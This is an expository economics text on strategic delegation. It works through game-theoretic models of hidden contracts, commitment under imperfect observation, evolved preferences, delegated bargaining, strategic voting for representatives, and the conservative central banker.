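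Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued on these grounds that hidden contracts can't serve as commitments if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows some contract would solve the ordinary principal–agent problem between them. When these conditions fail, Katz found, a hidden contract can commit the principal. For example, everyone may know that managers in an industry enjoy running large firms and that no affordable contract would overcome that preference. Firm 2 would then expect high output from firm 1 without seeing anyone's contract.

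Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, accept that Katz's result "creates severe difficulties" for the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, in which managers choose prices or quantities at the same time. But secrecy can benefit the owners in those models. When both owners could see each other's contracts, each paid a bonus of 2.4 and earned 11.52. If the contracts are secret, an owner who drops her bonus earns 12.96, because her manager then produces 3.6 units. Both owners therefore drop the bonus, and their profits return to 16. Secrecy gets them out of their prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more. When firms set prices instead of quantities, secrecy lowers the owners' profits from about 33.3 to 32.

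### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Hidden contracts can do more when the agent moves second. In a small ultimatum game from Koçkesen and Ok, the proposer can make a low offer, which gives him 5 and the responder 1, or a high offer, which gives him 1 and her 5. If she rejects, both get nothing. Playing for herself, she would accept the low offer, so he makes it.

Suppose she can now hire an agent on one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the agent only if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one. The weak contract pays him only if he accepts whatever he is offered. The proposer knows he is facing an agent but can't see the contract. If the proposer thinks the agent is at least 80% likely to have the tough contract, he does best to make the high offer, because a low one would earn him 5 at most 20% of the time.

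Suppose the proposer makes the high offer. Both a tough agent and a weak one would accept it, so the responder gains nothing by secretly switching to the weak contract, and the proposer has no reason to doubt that the agent is tough. This is therefore an equilibrium, and hiring the agent is worthwhile as long as his fee and the cost of the contract total less than 4.

The duopoly is different because the manager with a bonus produces more than his owner would like, given what firm 2 does. This lowers her profit every time, so she wants to undo the distortion in secret. A successful threat, by contrast, costs her nothing. The shareholders of Vickers's monopolist likewise have no reason to replace managers who would fight an entrant, as long as nobody enters the market.

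Promises, by contrast, fail when the opponent can't see the agent's utility. In Halpern and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an agent who copied the opponent's move earned his principal 10, because the opponent moved first and cooperated. But once the opponent has cooperated, the principal could get 11 from an agent who defects. If the opponent can't see which agent she has hired, he should expect the one who defects and so defect himself, which leaves both sides with 1.

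Koçkesen and Ok turn the difference into a theorem about games in which the players move one at a time, everyone sees each move, and only one side can hire an agent. Without delegation, the game must have a single subgame-perfect outcome. If hiring is cheap enough, the payoffs the principal can get in equilibrium, before paying for the agent, are those that meet two conditions:

- The payoff is at least what she would get in the subgame-perfect outcome.
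- It comes from a Nash equilibrium of the original game in which the opponent would act in his own interest at every point, including points that play never reaches.

A hidden agent thus lets the principal make threats that she wouldn't want to carry out, but she must still play a best response to what actually happens.

This can be worth a lot to a firm that moves second. If firm 1 chooses its output first in the duopoly, it normally produces 6 units, and firm 2 responds with 3 and earns 9. Suppose firm 2's manager has a contract that makes him produce enough to push the margin to zero if firm 1 produces more than 3 units, and maximise profit otherwise. If firm 1 expects this, it produces 3, the manager responds with 4.5, and firm 2 earns 20.25. Since 4.5 is the most profitable response to 3, firm 2's owner has no reason to change the contract. Firm 1's owner, who moves first, gains nothing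 from an agent of her own.

### Why the proposer might not believe it

The ultimatum game has another kind of equilibrium, in which the responder hires no agent and gets the low offer. She expects the proposer to treat any agent as probably weak. That belief is plausible because, for any given offer, a secretly tough agent never does better for her than a secretly weak one, and does worse if the offer is low.

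Koçkesen and Ok reply that the proposer should ask why the principal hired an agent. A weak agent would do what she would have done herself, and she has to pay him, so she must have hired him to be tough. This reasoning is called *forward induction*. Standard versions of it have technical problems in delegation games, so Koçkesen and Ok define their own requirement. A player who sees something unexpected should interpret it as part of another equilibrium in which it would have been expected, if there is one. Under this rule, and with low enough costs, the principal always hires an agent if some payoff allowed by the theorem is better than her subgame-perfect payoff.

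The same reasoning can also matter when both sides move at once, if the game has several equilibria. In the *battle of the sexes*, two players want to go to the same event but disagree about which. They get 3 and 1 at the first player's favourite, 1 and 3 at the second player's, and nothing if they go to different events. If only the first player can hire an agent, and hiring is cheap, both players go to her favourite event in every equilibrium that passes Koçkesen and Ok's test.

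For this to work, the proposer has to infer a motive from the mere presence of an agent, which is a lot to expect. In a laboratory ultimatum game, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders who used an agent with a hidden contract ended up with less, because proposers thought the agent was more willing to accept low offers. Koçkesen and Ok point out that these responders couldn't choose to play for themselves, so hiring an agent didn't reveal a motive.

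A modest chance that the proposer sees the contract would make the threat much easier to believe. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, show that hidden delegation can benefit players even when they could act for themselves. The benefit depends on how likely others are to observe the delegation, whether the same situation may recur, and whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions. In Koçkesen and Ok's game, suppose the proposer sees the contract with probability p and makes a low offer whenever he doesn't. A tough agent then earns the responder 5p on average, and a weak one earns 1. If p is above 1/5, the responder prefers the tough agent despite those low offers, so the proposer should expect a tough agent even when he can't see the contract.

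### Seeing the contract some of the time

Partial observation also restores some of the commitment value in the duopoly. Suppose firm 1's owner orders her manager to produce a fixed quantity, and firm 2 learns of the order with probability p. When it learns nothing, it responds to the quantity it expects. Firm 2 will react to a change in the order only some of the time, so the owner has less reason to raise output above 4. In equilibrium she orders

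q₁ = 12/(3 − p).

This gives 4 units if firm 2 never sees the order and 6 if it always does. At p = 1/2 she orders 4.8 units and earns 17.28, which captures more than half of the possible gain from 16 to 18. At p = 1/10 she earns about 16.27. Her profit falls steadily toward 16 as observation gets rarer, but it stays above 16 as long as there is any chance that firm 2 sees the order.

This assumes that when firm 2 does see an order, it sees it correctly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a tiny chance of error would eliminate the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, which we can read as a duopoly in which each firm chooses between two outputs. The leader's payoff comes first.

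| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the usual amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces the usual amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader is always better off with the usual amount, so both choose it and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before choosing, the leader produces a lot, the follower produces little, and the leader gets 5.

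Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. There is no longer an equilibrium in which the leader is certain to produce a lot. If the follower expected that, she would dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and produce little regardless. The leader could then get 6 by switching to the usual amount. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both firms produce the usual amount and the follower ignores the report.

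van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out randomised strategies. With those included, the game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas that also fit the payoffs in the table. If the report is wrong with probability ε, then in this equilibrium

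- the leader produces a lot with probability 1 − ε
- the follower produces little after a report of high output
- after a report of the usual output, the follower still produces little with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

With ε at 1%, the leader actually produces the usual amount 1% of the time. A report of the usual amount is then equally likely to be true or an error, so the follower has a reason to take it seriously. After such a report, she produces little 49% of the time and the usual amount 51% of the time, just often enough that the leader doesn't prefer to switch. The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost the full 5. Even when 10% of reports are wrong, he gets about 4.88. Turocy's calculations show that a high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the report is at least 75% accurate.

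So the leader's advantage can survive noise, but noise adds equilibria without it, and theorists disagree about which equilibrium the players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection favours the outcome near full commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of the reply to games with more players by showing that, for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise has equilibria close to it when the noise is small. But Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, studied Bagwell's example under a range of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all of them allow play to settle where the leader has no advantage. Huck and Müller's laboratory players mostly ended up near the commitment outcome, which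 is some evidence for van Damme and Hurkens.

Commitment can also lose its value when the follower can observe it accurately but has to pay to do so. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leaves both players with what they would get if the follower couldn't look at all. A follower who is sure of the leader's choice won't pay to check it, and a leader who knows that nobody will check has no reason to stick to his commitment. Commitment regains its value in models where players sometimes make mistakes, because the follower then has a reason to check.

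These results concern actions, but they also apply to contracts. If firm 2 is sure that firm 1's manager has a bonus of 3, it will assume that a leaked contract without the bonus is inaccurate, so firm 1's owner can drop the bonus without firm 2 reacting. The tough agent in the ultimatum game is more robust. As long as the proposer is confident enough that the agent is tough to make a high offer whatever he hears, the responder gains nothing by using an agent who isn't.

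### Changing the contract after the other side has moved

A threat that works even when the agent's utility is hidden may still fail because the principal can withdraw it. In the ultimatum game over 10 units, an agent who rejected anything below 9 got his principal an offer of 9. But if the proposer offers 8 instead, the principal would want to cancel the agent's instructions, pay him his fee plus a little extra, and take the 8. The principal and the agent would both gain. A proposer who expects this can ignore the threat and offer 1.

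Making the original contract public doesn't help, since a later one can replace it. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that if the principal and agent have the same information and can renegotiate at any time at no cost, delegation has no commitment value, whether or not others can see the contract. In that case, the agent will always end up doing what the principal would want at that moment.

Even a small cost can prevent this. In Koçkesen and Ok's game, a low offer is worth only 1 to the responder, so she won't spend 1 or more on a new contract to accept it. If each contract costs 1.5 to write and the agent's fee is 0.5, she won't renegotiate after a low offer. She still gains by hiring the agent, because she keeps 3 of the 5 from a high offer instead of the 1 she would get on her own.

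The source of the agent's toughness also matters. A contractual penalty is money that passes between principal and agent, so together they lose nothing by cancelling it. Schelling's sadist enjoys hurting people regardless of his contract, so the gang's boss would have to compensate him for holding back. This makes the sadist harder to renegotiate with, though the boss may still be able to send him home.

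Private information can have the same effect as a cost. Koçkesen and Ok report that Mathias Dewatripont (1988) and Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard (1995) found that a public contract can keep some commitment value if the principal and agent have different information when they sign it, even though they can renegotiate before play begins. Both studies concern games in which the two sides move simultaneously, so it is natural to assume that renegotiation stops when play begins. That assumption is stronger in a sequential game, where the temptation to renegotiate comes after the opponent has moved.

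Private information can also prevent a deal between the principal and the agent at that later point. Suppose an opponent offers 4, and the agent is equally likely to need 1 or 3 to give up rejecting it. If the principal knew which, she would pay it and accept the offer. If only the agent knows, she can pay 3 and keep 1 for certain, or offer him 1 and keep 3 half the time. The second is better for her on average, so half the time the agent refuses her payment and the opponent's offer is rejected. The opponent therefore still has some reason to offer more, even though he knows that the principal is trying to back out.

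### When selection chooses the preferences

People have preferences that no principal gave them, and some of these look like commitments. A vengeful person will accept a loss to punish a cheat, so others may be slower to cheat him. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study such preferences that economists call the *indirect evolutionary approach*. People act on their own preferences, but a separate set of payoffs, their *fitness*, determines which preferences become more common. Fitness corresponds to u, and a person's preferences correspond to v. Heifetz and colleagues applied their theorem about distortions to this setting.

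Observability is just as important here. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, note that the approach usually assumes people can at least partly see each other's preferences. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) let the degree of observability vary. In their model, members of a large population play in random pairs, any preferences can arise by mutation, and each player sees the other's preferences with probability p.

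Suppose the population plays Halpern and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 10. Everyone defects and earns 1. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so any behaviour is a best response for them. They cooperate when they recognise each other and defect otherwise, a trick biologists and economists call a *secret handshake*. Against the old population they earn 1, like everyone else. When two newcomers meet, each cooperates with probability p, so each earns 1 + 9p on average. This is more than 1 whenever p is above 0, so the newcomers spread.

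When people always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can survive in Dekel and colleagues' model, because a handshake would destabilize any other outcome. When they never do, a population of cooperators can be invaded by selfish newcomers, who defect unnoticed and earn 11. Only Nash equilibria of the game in fitness payoffs can then survive. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) reports an earlier finding by Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) that selfish preferences are stable in a wide range of settings if nobody can see anyone else's preferences and people interact in relatively small groups. This matches Katz's result, with selection taking the place of the principal.

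If people nearly always see each other's preferences, an outcome in which nobody randomises must still be efficient to survive. If they hardly ever do, it must still be a Nash equilibrium. But meeting the relevant requirement doesn't guarantee that an outcome survives. In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomers can upset mutual defection even when p is only 5%, in which case they earn 1.45 against each other. Tu and Juang give a similar example in which mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium but is unstable for any positive p. At low values of p, that game has no stable outcome without randomising.

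Tu and Juang also give each role its own population, such as buyers and sellers. With two populations, an outcome is stable at every level of observability if it is Pareto optimal and each player would strictly lose by changing her action alone. With three or more, newcomers in several populations may together upset such an outcome, so stability requires stronger conditions.

### Lying about preferences, and choosing partners

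If people can gain by looking vengeful or cooperative, others will gain by faking it. Heller and Mohlin credit Larry Samuelson with the objection that mimics could display a preference for cooperation and then defect. They respond with a model in which the ability to deceive evolves too. Each person has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. A person at a higher level sometimes deceives one at a lower level. When she does, she sees his preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. If deception fails, or both are at the same level, they see each other's preferences.

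In almost all games, only efficient outcomes are stable even with this very strong form of deception, though not every efficient outcome is. Heller and Mohlin divide each higher level's extra cost by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level, and call the smallest result the *effective cost of deception*. If players can punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable only when this cost exceeds what a player could gain by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector gains 1 against a cooperator. Suppose deceiving costs 0.3 and works half the time. The effective cost is then 0.6, so deceivers can invade a population of cooperators. If the same ability cost 0.6, the effective cost would be 1.2 and cooperation would be stable.

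The result depends on people at the same level seeing each other's preferences perfectly, so that mutants at the top level can still use a secret handshake. The outcome could be different if equally clever people regularly fooled each other.

Whether players are paired at random also matters. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a 2013 result by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in which people meet others with the same preferences more often than they would by chance. Selection then favours people who give some weight to what would happen if their partner acted as they do, even though nobody can see anyone's preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 10 if the partner cooperates, an extra 10% chance of meeting someone with the same preferences is enough to offset the loss.

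Wang and Wu also let people choose their partners. An invented game shows how simple preferences can fail. Two partners each choose to lead or to assist. If they take different roles, the leader gets 9 and the assistant gets 1. If they take the same role, each gets 2. Two selfish people both insist on leading and get 2 each. People who care only about the pair's total will take different roles, but they don't mind who gets the 9, so a selfish person can team up with one of them and lead every time.

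Two kinds of preference avoid both problems when people can see each other's types. *Morally constrained selfish* people care first about the pair's total and then about their own share. One who receives only the 1 will leave, find another of her kind, and toss a coin for the roles, so each expects 5. *Parochial efficient* people also want the highest total, but they get no satisfaction from partnering with a different type. They seek each other out and share the full 10.

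When types are hidden, only parochial types keep their advantage in general. A morally constrained person may decide not to leave her partner, because she might end up with a selfish stranger who agrees to the coin toss and then leads whatever the result. A parochial person has nothing to lose by leaving a partner of another type, because she gets no satisfaction from that partner and a stranger of the wrong type would be no worse. In Wang and Wu's model, every stable arrangement matches people with their own type. Selection therefore needn't favour selfishness when preferences are hidden but people choose their partners, although it does when partners are matched at random. However, the model describes only the end point of a search without frictions, not how people would reach it.

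### How far selection resembles a principal

Whether a principal or selection picks v, an analyst can compare the true payoffs that different values of v earn. Hidden preferences favour v = u in both cases, at least when both sides move at the same time and players are matched at random.

However, a person can't cancel his own temper the way an owner cancels a contract. If a vengeful man could become forgiving as soon as revenge was against his interests, his anger would deter nobody. Evolved preferences are therefore harder to renegotiate than contracts. But they are also harder to verify, because a principal can publish a contract or lodge it with a third party, while a person can only show signs of his feelings, which others can learn to imitate.

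A principal may also find it hard to copy the preferences that do best under selection. People with parochial efficient preferences care about their partner's type even when they can't see it. A contract could reward an agent only for deals with agents on the same contract, much as Tennenholtz's programs cooperate only with copies of themselves, but somebody would have to check the other agent's contract before paying the reward.

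The largest difference is in who benefits from a new v. A principal chooses the v that is best for her against the opponents she expects to face. When both owners did this in the duopoly, each firm produced 4.8 units and earned 11.52. In a large population of such firms with visible preferences, a few newcomers could produce 4.8 units against everyone else and 3 against each other. They would earn 11.52 in most matches and 18 when they met each other, so they would spread. An owner with a single rival can't gain this way on her own, because the rival's owner would have to adopt the same contract.

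## What should a representative in bargaining or politics want?

Lawyers, union negotiators, legislators and central bankers act for other people, who often choose them partly for their views. The models in this section assume that the other side knows those views. That assumption is more plausible for a politician with a voting record than for a lawyer with a private contract.

### Dividing a sum of money

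In the ultimatum game, one side makes a single final offer. When neither side can make such an offer, economists often predict the outcome with the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash published in 1950. The solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility without a deal.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no agreement that both sides would prefer, and it treats sides in identical positions identically. The deal also stays the same if agreements the sides wouldn't have chosen are removed, or if either side's utility undergoes a positive affine transformation. A delegate who acts on 100u + 50 therefore gets the same deal as one who acts on u.

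Suppose two sides divide 100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first side gets x and has utility xᵃ, and the second has utility (100 − x)ᵇ. A side with an exponent of 1 is *risk neutral*, meaning it cares only about the average amount it receives. A side with an exponent of 0.5 is *risk averse*, and would accept a certain 25 instead of a coin toss for 100.

The product xᵃ(100 − x)ᵇ is largest where a/x = b/(100 − x), which gives

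x = 100a/(a + b).

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the first side gets 66.7 and the second gets 33.3.

The fractions a/x and b/(100 − x) also show why the less cautious side gets more. Each is roughly the chance of losing the whole deal that a side would accept to gain one more unit. At an even split, the risk-neutral side would accept a 2% chance and the cautious side only 1%, so the risk-neutral side can push harder. When the risk-neutral side gets 66.7, both would accept 1.5%. In Rasmusen's (2020) *Back to Bargaining Basics*, each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the chance that talks break down. There too, the more risk-averse player ends up with the smaller share.

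Now suppose both principals have an exponent of 0.5. If both send aligned delegates, each gets 50. If only one sends a risk-neutral delegate, that principal gets 66.7. If both send risk-neutral delegates, each gets 50 again.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed this competition for bargainers who can claim any utility function that isn't risk loving. Each bargainer's best claim is risk neutrality, whatever the other side does, and the result is an equal division. If delegates could be risk loving, no exponent would be best, because a higher one would always get more. Against a risk-neutral opponent, a delegate with an exponent of 2 would get 66.7, and one with an exponent of 4 would get 80.

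The competition can also shift money from one principal to the other. If one principal is risk neutral and the other has an exponent of 0.5, aligned delegates would agree on 66.7 for the first and 33.3 for the second. When both can choose their delegates, the cautious principal hires someone bolder and gets 50.

With several goods, the sides can also misstate which goods they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studies a game in which two people each submit a utility function and a bargaining rule, such as Nash's, divides the goods accordingly. One equilibrium outcome is the division they would reach by splitting everything equally and then trading at market prices according to their true preferences. (Sobel adds a technical constraint on what each may buy.) Suppose they are dividing 12 apples and 12 oranges. One would spend two-thirds of any budget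 on apples, and the other would spend two-thirds on oranges. Each starts with 6 of each fruit, they trade one for one, and each ends up with 8 of their favourite and 4 of the other. So the outcome can be efficient even when both sides misstate their preferences.

### Hiring a lawyer, and losing the deal

In Nash's solution the talks never fail, so the principal benefits from her delegate's boldness without bearing any risk, but real negotiations sometimes fail. Suppose a cautious principal's delegate can accept 45 or hold out for 60 with a 20% chance of getting nothing. A risk-neutral delegate holds out, because 80% of 60 is 48. His principal, whose utility function has an exponent of 0.5, would rather have the 45.

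In *Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones 1989), both sides choose their negotiators at the same time. In the main case, each side sends someone whose preferences differ from its own, unless the two sides have identical preferences. This may help one side and hurt the other, but often both do worse than if they had represented themselves.

An invented example of a joint project shows how both principals can lose, although here even identical principals distort their negotiators' preferences. Two towns each value a bridge at 10. The total cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, so the bridge is always worth building. Once the cost is known, the towns' negotiators split it so that both gain the same amount, each by his own valuation. If each negotiator shares his town's valuation, each town gains 5 on average.

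Suppose the first town sends a negotiator who values the bridge at only 5. If the cost is 8, his town pays 1.5 and the other town pays 6.5, instead of 4 each. But if the cost is 17, the two negotiators' valuations add up to only 15, so the towns don't build the bridge. On average, the first town gains 6.56 and the second gains 2.81.

The second town can respond by sending a similar negotiator. The towns then build the bridge only if the cost is below 10, which happens half the time, and each town gains 3.75 on average. Neither town would do better with a different negotiator, given the one the other has sent. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the loss comes entirely from bridges they fail to build.

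A hired negotiator also has interests of his own. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* considers a seller who needs one contract both to motivate an intermediary and to gain an advantage over the buyer. If the contract can't commit the intermediary, the best one is linear, like a plain commission. A contract that commits him can improve the seller's bargaining position. For example, a broker who earns a commission only on the part of the price above 300,000 has no reason to accept less, but he has little reason to work hard if he thinks no buyer will pay that much.

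### Voting for someone who wants to spend more

In an election, many principals choose one representative. Political economists often simplify this by treating the *median voter* as the principal. If the issue is public spending, for example, half of the district's voters want at least as much as she does and half want at most as much. Under fairly general conditions, her favourite candidate can beat any other in a majority vote. She may have reason to elect someone whose preferences differ from her own.

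*Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods* (Besley and Coate, 2003) shows how a shared budget creates a conflict between districts. Suppose two districts can build parks at a cost of 1 per park. The median voter in each district has utility 10·ln(g) minus her tax, where g is the number of parks in her district. If her district paid for its own parks, she would want 10. Now suppose the two districts split the total bill, and their representatives choose the numbers of parks that maximise the sum of the representatives' own utilities. Representatives who share the median voters' preferences would still build 10 parks in each district.

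But the median voter pays only half the cost of an extra park in her district, so she wants 20. She can get them by electing someone who values parks twice as much as she does. Her utility then rises from 13.0 to 15.0, while the utility of the other district's median voter, who helps pay for the extra parks, falls from 13.0 to 8.0. The other district has the same incentive. When both elect such representatives, each district builds 20 parks and each median voter's utility is 10.0.

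The incentive weakens if people also use the other district's parks. Suppose the median voter gives weight k to parks in the other district and 1 − k to parks in her own. She elects a representative who values parks at 20[(1 − k)² + k²], while she values them at 10. The table shows how many parks each district builds. The ideal number is 10 in every row.

| Weight on the other district's parks (k) | Shared budget | Separate budgets |
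|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

With separate budgets, each district ignores the benefit to its neighbour and builds too little. In this example, sharing a budget is better for both districts once k exceeds about 0.24.

Districts with different tastes may elect people at opposite extremes. Suppose k = 0.5, and one district's median voter wants 8 parks in each district while the other's wants 12. The representatives settle on the average of their own preferred numbers. The first voter elects someone who wants fewer than 8, the second responds with someone who wants more than 12, and so on until the first voter's representative wants none and the second's wants 24. Each district then gets 12 parks, which is what the second voter wanted.

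The result also depends on how legislators behave. In a less cooperative version of Besley and Coate's model, a randomly chosen representative sets the whole budget. The median voter elects someone with her own preferences, because her representative matters only when he decides alone, and that is a decision problem. The outcome can still be bad. With k = 0, the representative in power builds 20 parks in his own district and none in the other.

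### Costs that stay at home

For some shared policies, voters choose representatives who value the policy less than they do, rather than enthusiasts, in the hope that the other side will do more. In the model in *Why Does Centralisation Fail to Internalise Policy Externalities?* (Dur and Roelfsema, 2002), this happens when the policy has costs that a common budget can't cover, such as casualties in a peacekeeping mission or the burden of environmental rules on local industry, and these costs are large enough.

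Suppose two countries supply troops, and each bears the full cost of its own. Troops benefit the other country half as much as the country that sends them. With the same kind of utility as in the parks example, the ideal is 15 units of troops from each country. Acting separately, each would send 10. If they negotiate through representatives, each median voter chooses one who values troops about 17% less than she does, and each country sends 12.5. Negotiation therefore achieves only half of the possible increase from 10 to 15.

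Dur and Roelfsema find that this shortfall is worst when the benefits to the other side are moderate. Without such benefits, a country has no reason to influence what its neighbour does. If each country benefits as much from its neighbour's troops as from its own, both want the same total. Dur and Roelfsema also derive ways of sharing costs that make voters want representatives like themselves. If money could cover all the costs in the troops example, each country should pay two-thirds of its own bill and one-third of its neighbour's, because those are the proportions in which they benefit.

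Even when governments decide separately, voters can have a reason to elect a representative whose preferences differ from their own. Cheikbossian (2015) shows that the direction of the difference depends on whether the districts' public goods are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, the neighbouring district builds more when ours builds less, so voters may elect a reluctant representative to shift the work to the neighbour, which makes underprovision worse. If they are complements, the neighbour builds more when we do, so voters may elect an enthusiastic representative to get both districts to build more. Nishimura and Terai (2010), in *Strategic Voting on Environmental Policy Making*, re-examine the same incentive in countries that pollute each other, where voters' support for politicians less green than themselves is called a "political race to the bottom".

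### How the voting rule changes the choice

In the bridge negotiation, reluctance got a town better terms because the bridge needed both towns' consent. In a legislature that decides by majority, the others can leave a reluctant member out. *Strategic delegation and voting rules* (Harstad, 2010) combines the two effects in one model.

In an invented example, a project is worth 10 to each of three districts, and members can attach payments between districts to it. The members who make the deal split the gains equally, as measured by their own valuations. Suppose first that all three members must agree, and district 1 sends a member who values the project at only 4. The members' valuations add up to 24, so each must get 8, and the other two districts pay district 1 a total of 4. Since the project is really worth 10 to district 1, that district ends up with 14 and the others with 8 each.

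Now suppose two votes are enough, and the two members in the majority can tax the third district 6. If all three members are aligned, each district has a two-thirds chance of getting 13 and a one-third chance of getting 4, for an average of 10. If district 1 sends a reluctant member, he would cost a partner too much, so the other two leave him out and his district gets 4. If it instead sends a member who values the project at 11, he is the cheapest partner, so he is always in the majority. The deal is then worth 13.5 to him and 12.5 to his district, well above the average of 10 when all three members are aligned.

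The other districts would respond by sending even keener members. In Harstad's model, random changes in the project's value to each district after the election limit this competition, because no district can be sure of a place in the majority. As the required majority rises, there are fewer districts outside it to tax and more inside it to share the proceeds, so districts choose more reluctant representatives. Weak protection for the minority leads them to choose keener ones, because a district left out of the majority then loses more.

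These effects change which voting rule is best. The economist Knut Wicksell argued for unanimity in 1896 because a majority will approve projects that cost the minority more than they benefit the majority. In Harstad's 2008 draft, unanimity is best if every representative shares his district's preferences. When districts choose representatives strategically, unanimity leads them to send people who reject too many worthwhile projects. The best rule is then usually a majority short of unanimity. Under that rule, representatives are still somewhat reluctant to approve projects, which offsets the majority's neglect of the minority's costs.

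Harstad suggests this may help explain why observers describe the Council of the European Union as more attached to the status quo than the Commission or the European Parliament. The Council typically requires unanimity or a large majority, while the other two decide by simple majority. The evidence is only suggestive, because the three bodies also differ in how their members get their jobs and what else they do.

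Council members, for example, are ministers at home. A country that chose a minister for his reluctance in Brussels would also get his decisions on domestic matters, where nobody else is reacting to his preferences and his bias only does harm. Harstad shows that the more such decisions a representative makes, the closer his preferences should be to his principal's. If the harm from biased domestic decisions is large enough, unanimity works well again.

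### The conservative central banker

The best-known application to an appointed official is Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 article *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. In its simplest form, a government appoints a central banker, workers and firms agree on wages, and the banker then chooses inflation, p. Wages already reflect the inflation that people expect, pᵉ, so only unexpected inflation raises output:

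y = p − pᵉ.

Society would like output of 2 and no inflation. Its loss is

½[(y − 2)² + p²].

A banker who shares society's weights takes wages as given and chooses inflation p = (pᵉ + 2)/2. If people expected no inflation, he would choose 1 and raise output to 1. But people can predict this, so they expect higher inflation, and their expectations are correct only at p = 2. Output is then 0, and society's loss is ½(4 + 4) = 4. A banker who cares only about inflation chooses p = 0. People expect that, so output is again 0, but society's loss is ½(4 + 0) = 2.

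The aligned banker gives society inflation without the extra output, even though each of his choices is the best one given what people expect. The stricter banker does better because wage setters respond to him, as the buyer responded to the stubborn broker.

If this were the whole problem, the government would always appoint someone who cared only about inflation. But the economy also suffers shocks after wages are set, and a little inflation can soften a slump. Let output be p − pᵉ + s, where s is a shock that averages 0 and has variance V. The banker sees s before choosing p, and puts a weight w on inflation where society puts 1. His choice is

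p = 2/w − s/(1 + w).

The first term is the average inflation that everyone expects, and a higher w reduces it. The second is his response to the shock, and a higher w reduces that too. Society's expected loss is

2 + 2/w² + V(1 + w²)/[2(1 + w)²].

The table gives this loss for shocks that are equally likely to be positive or negative.

| Banker's weight on inflation | No shocks | Shocks of ±2 | Shocks of ±4 |
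|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society's) | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 3.47 | 7.22 |
| Cares only about inflation | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The best weight is about 3.2 with shocks of ±2 and about 1.9 with shocks of ±4. With the larger shocks, a banker who cares only about inflation is worse than an aligned one. For any shocks of this kind, the best weight is finite but above 1. Raising w slightly above society's own value reduces average inflation and does almost no harm, for the same reason that a small sales bonus helped the owner in the duopoly.

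The government also has to avoid overruling the banker once wages are set, when it will be tempted to, much as a principal may be tempted to renegotiate an agent's contract. Rogoff's argument is therefore usually an argument for both an independent central bank and a conservative banker.

### Mirrors and trustees

Political thinkers disagree about what a representative should want. John Adams wrote in 1776 that an assembly should be an exact portrait of the people in miniature, and should think and feel as they do. On this view, a representative should mirror his constituents. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Burke's representative is a trustee who pursues his constituents' interests even when they disagree with him about how.

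In a decision problem, the two ideals are compatible. The best representative mirrors his constituents' utility function (v = u) and acts as a trustee by using his own better information. Adams and Burke disagree mainly about whose beliefs should guide the decision.

In Rogoff's model, a banker who mirrors society's preferences produces inflation of 2 and a loss of 4, and so does a trustee who decides what would serve society best after wages are set. The conservative banker serves society better because he doesn't pursue its interests case by case. A defender of Burke could reply that a wise trustee would see this and keep inflation low. That works only if people believe he will keep it low even when surprise inflation would benefit them, which means he must care about something besides the outcome at hand, such as keeping his word.

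In Besley and Coate's model, identical districts that share a budget would all gain if each elected a mirror and the representatives cooperated, but each district gains by electing an enthusiast, whatever the others do. A norm that representatives should resemble their voters might therefore be worth having for the same reason as an agreement between the two towns to send honest negotiators, though it would be as hard to enforce. When chance gives one representative all the power, each district wants a mirror even without such a norm. In Harstad's model, whether a district wants a reluctant, faithful or eager representative depends on how many votes a proposal needs, so the model by itself supports neither ideal.

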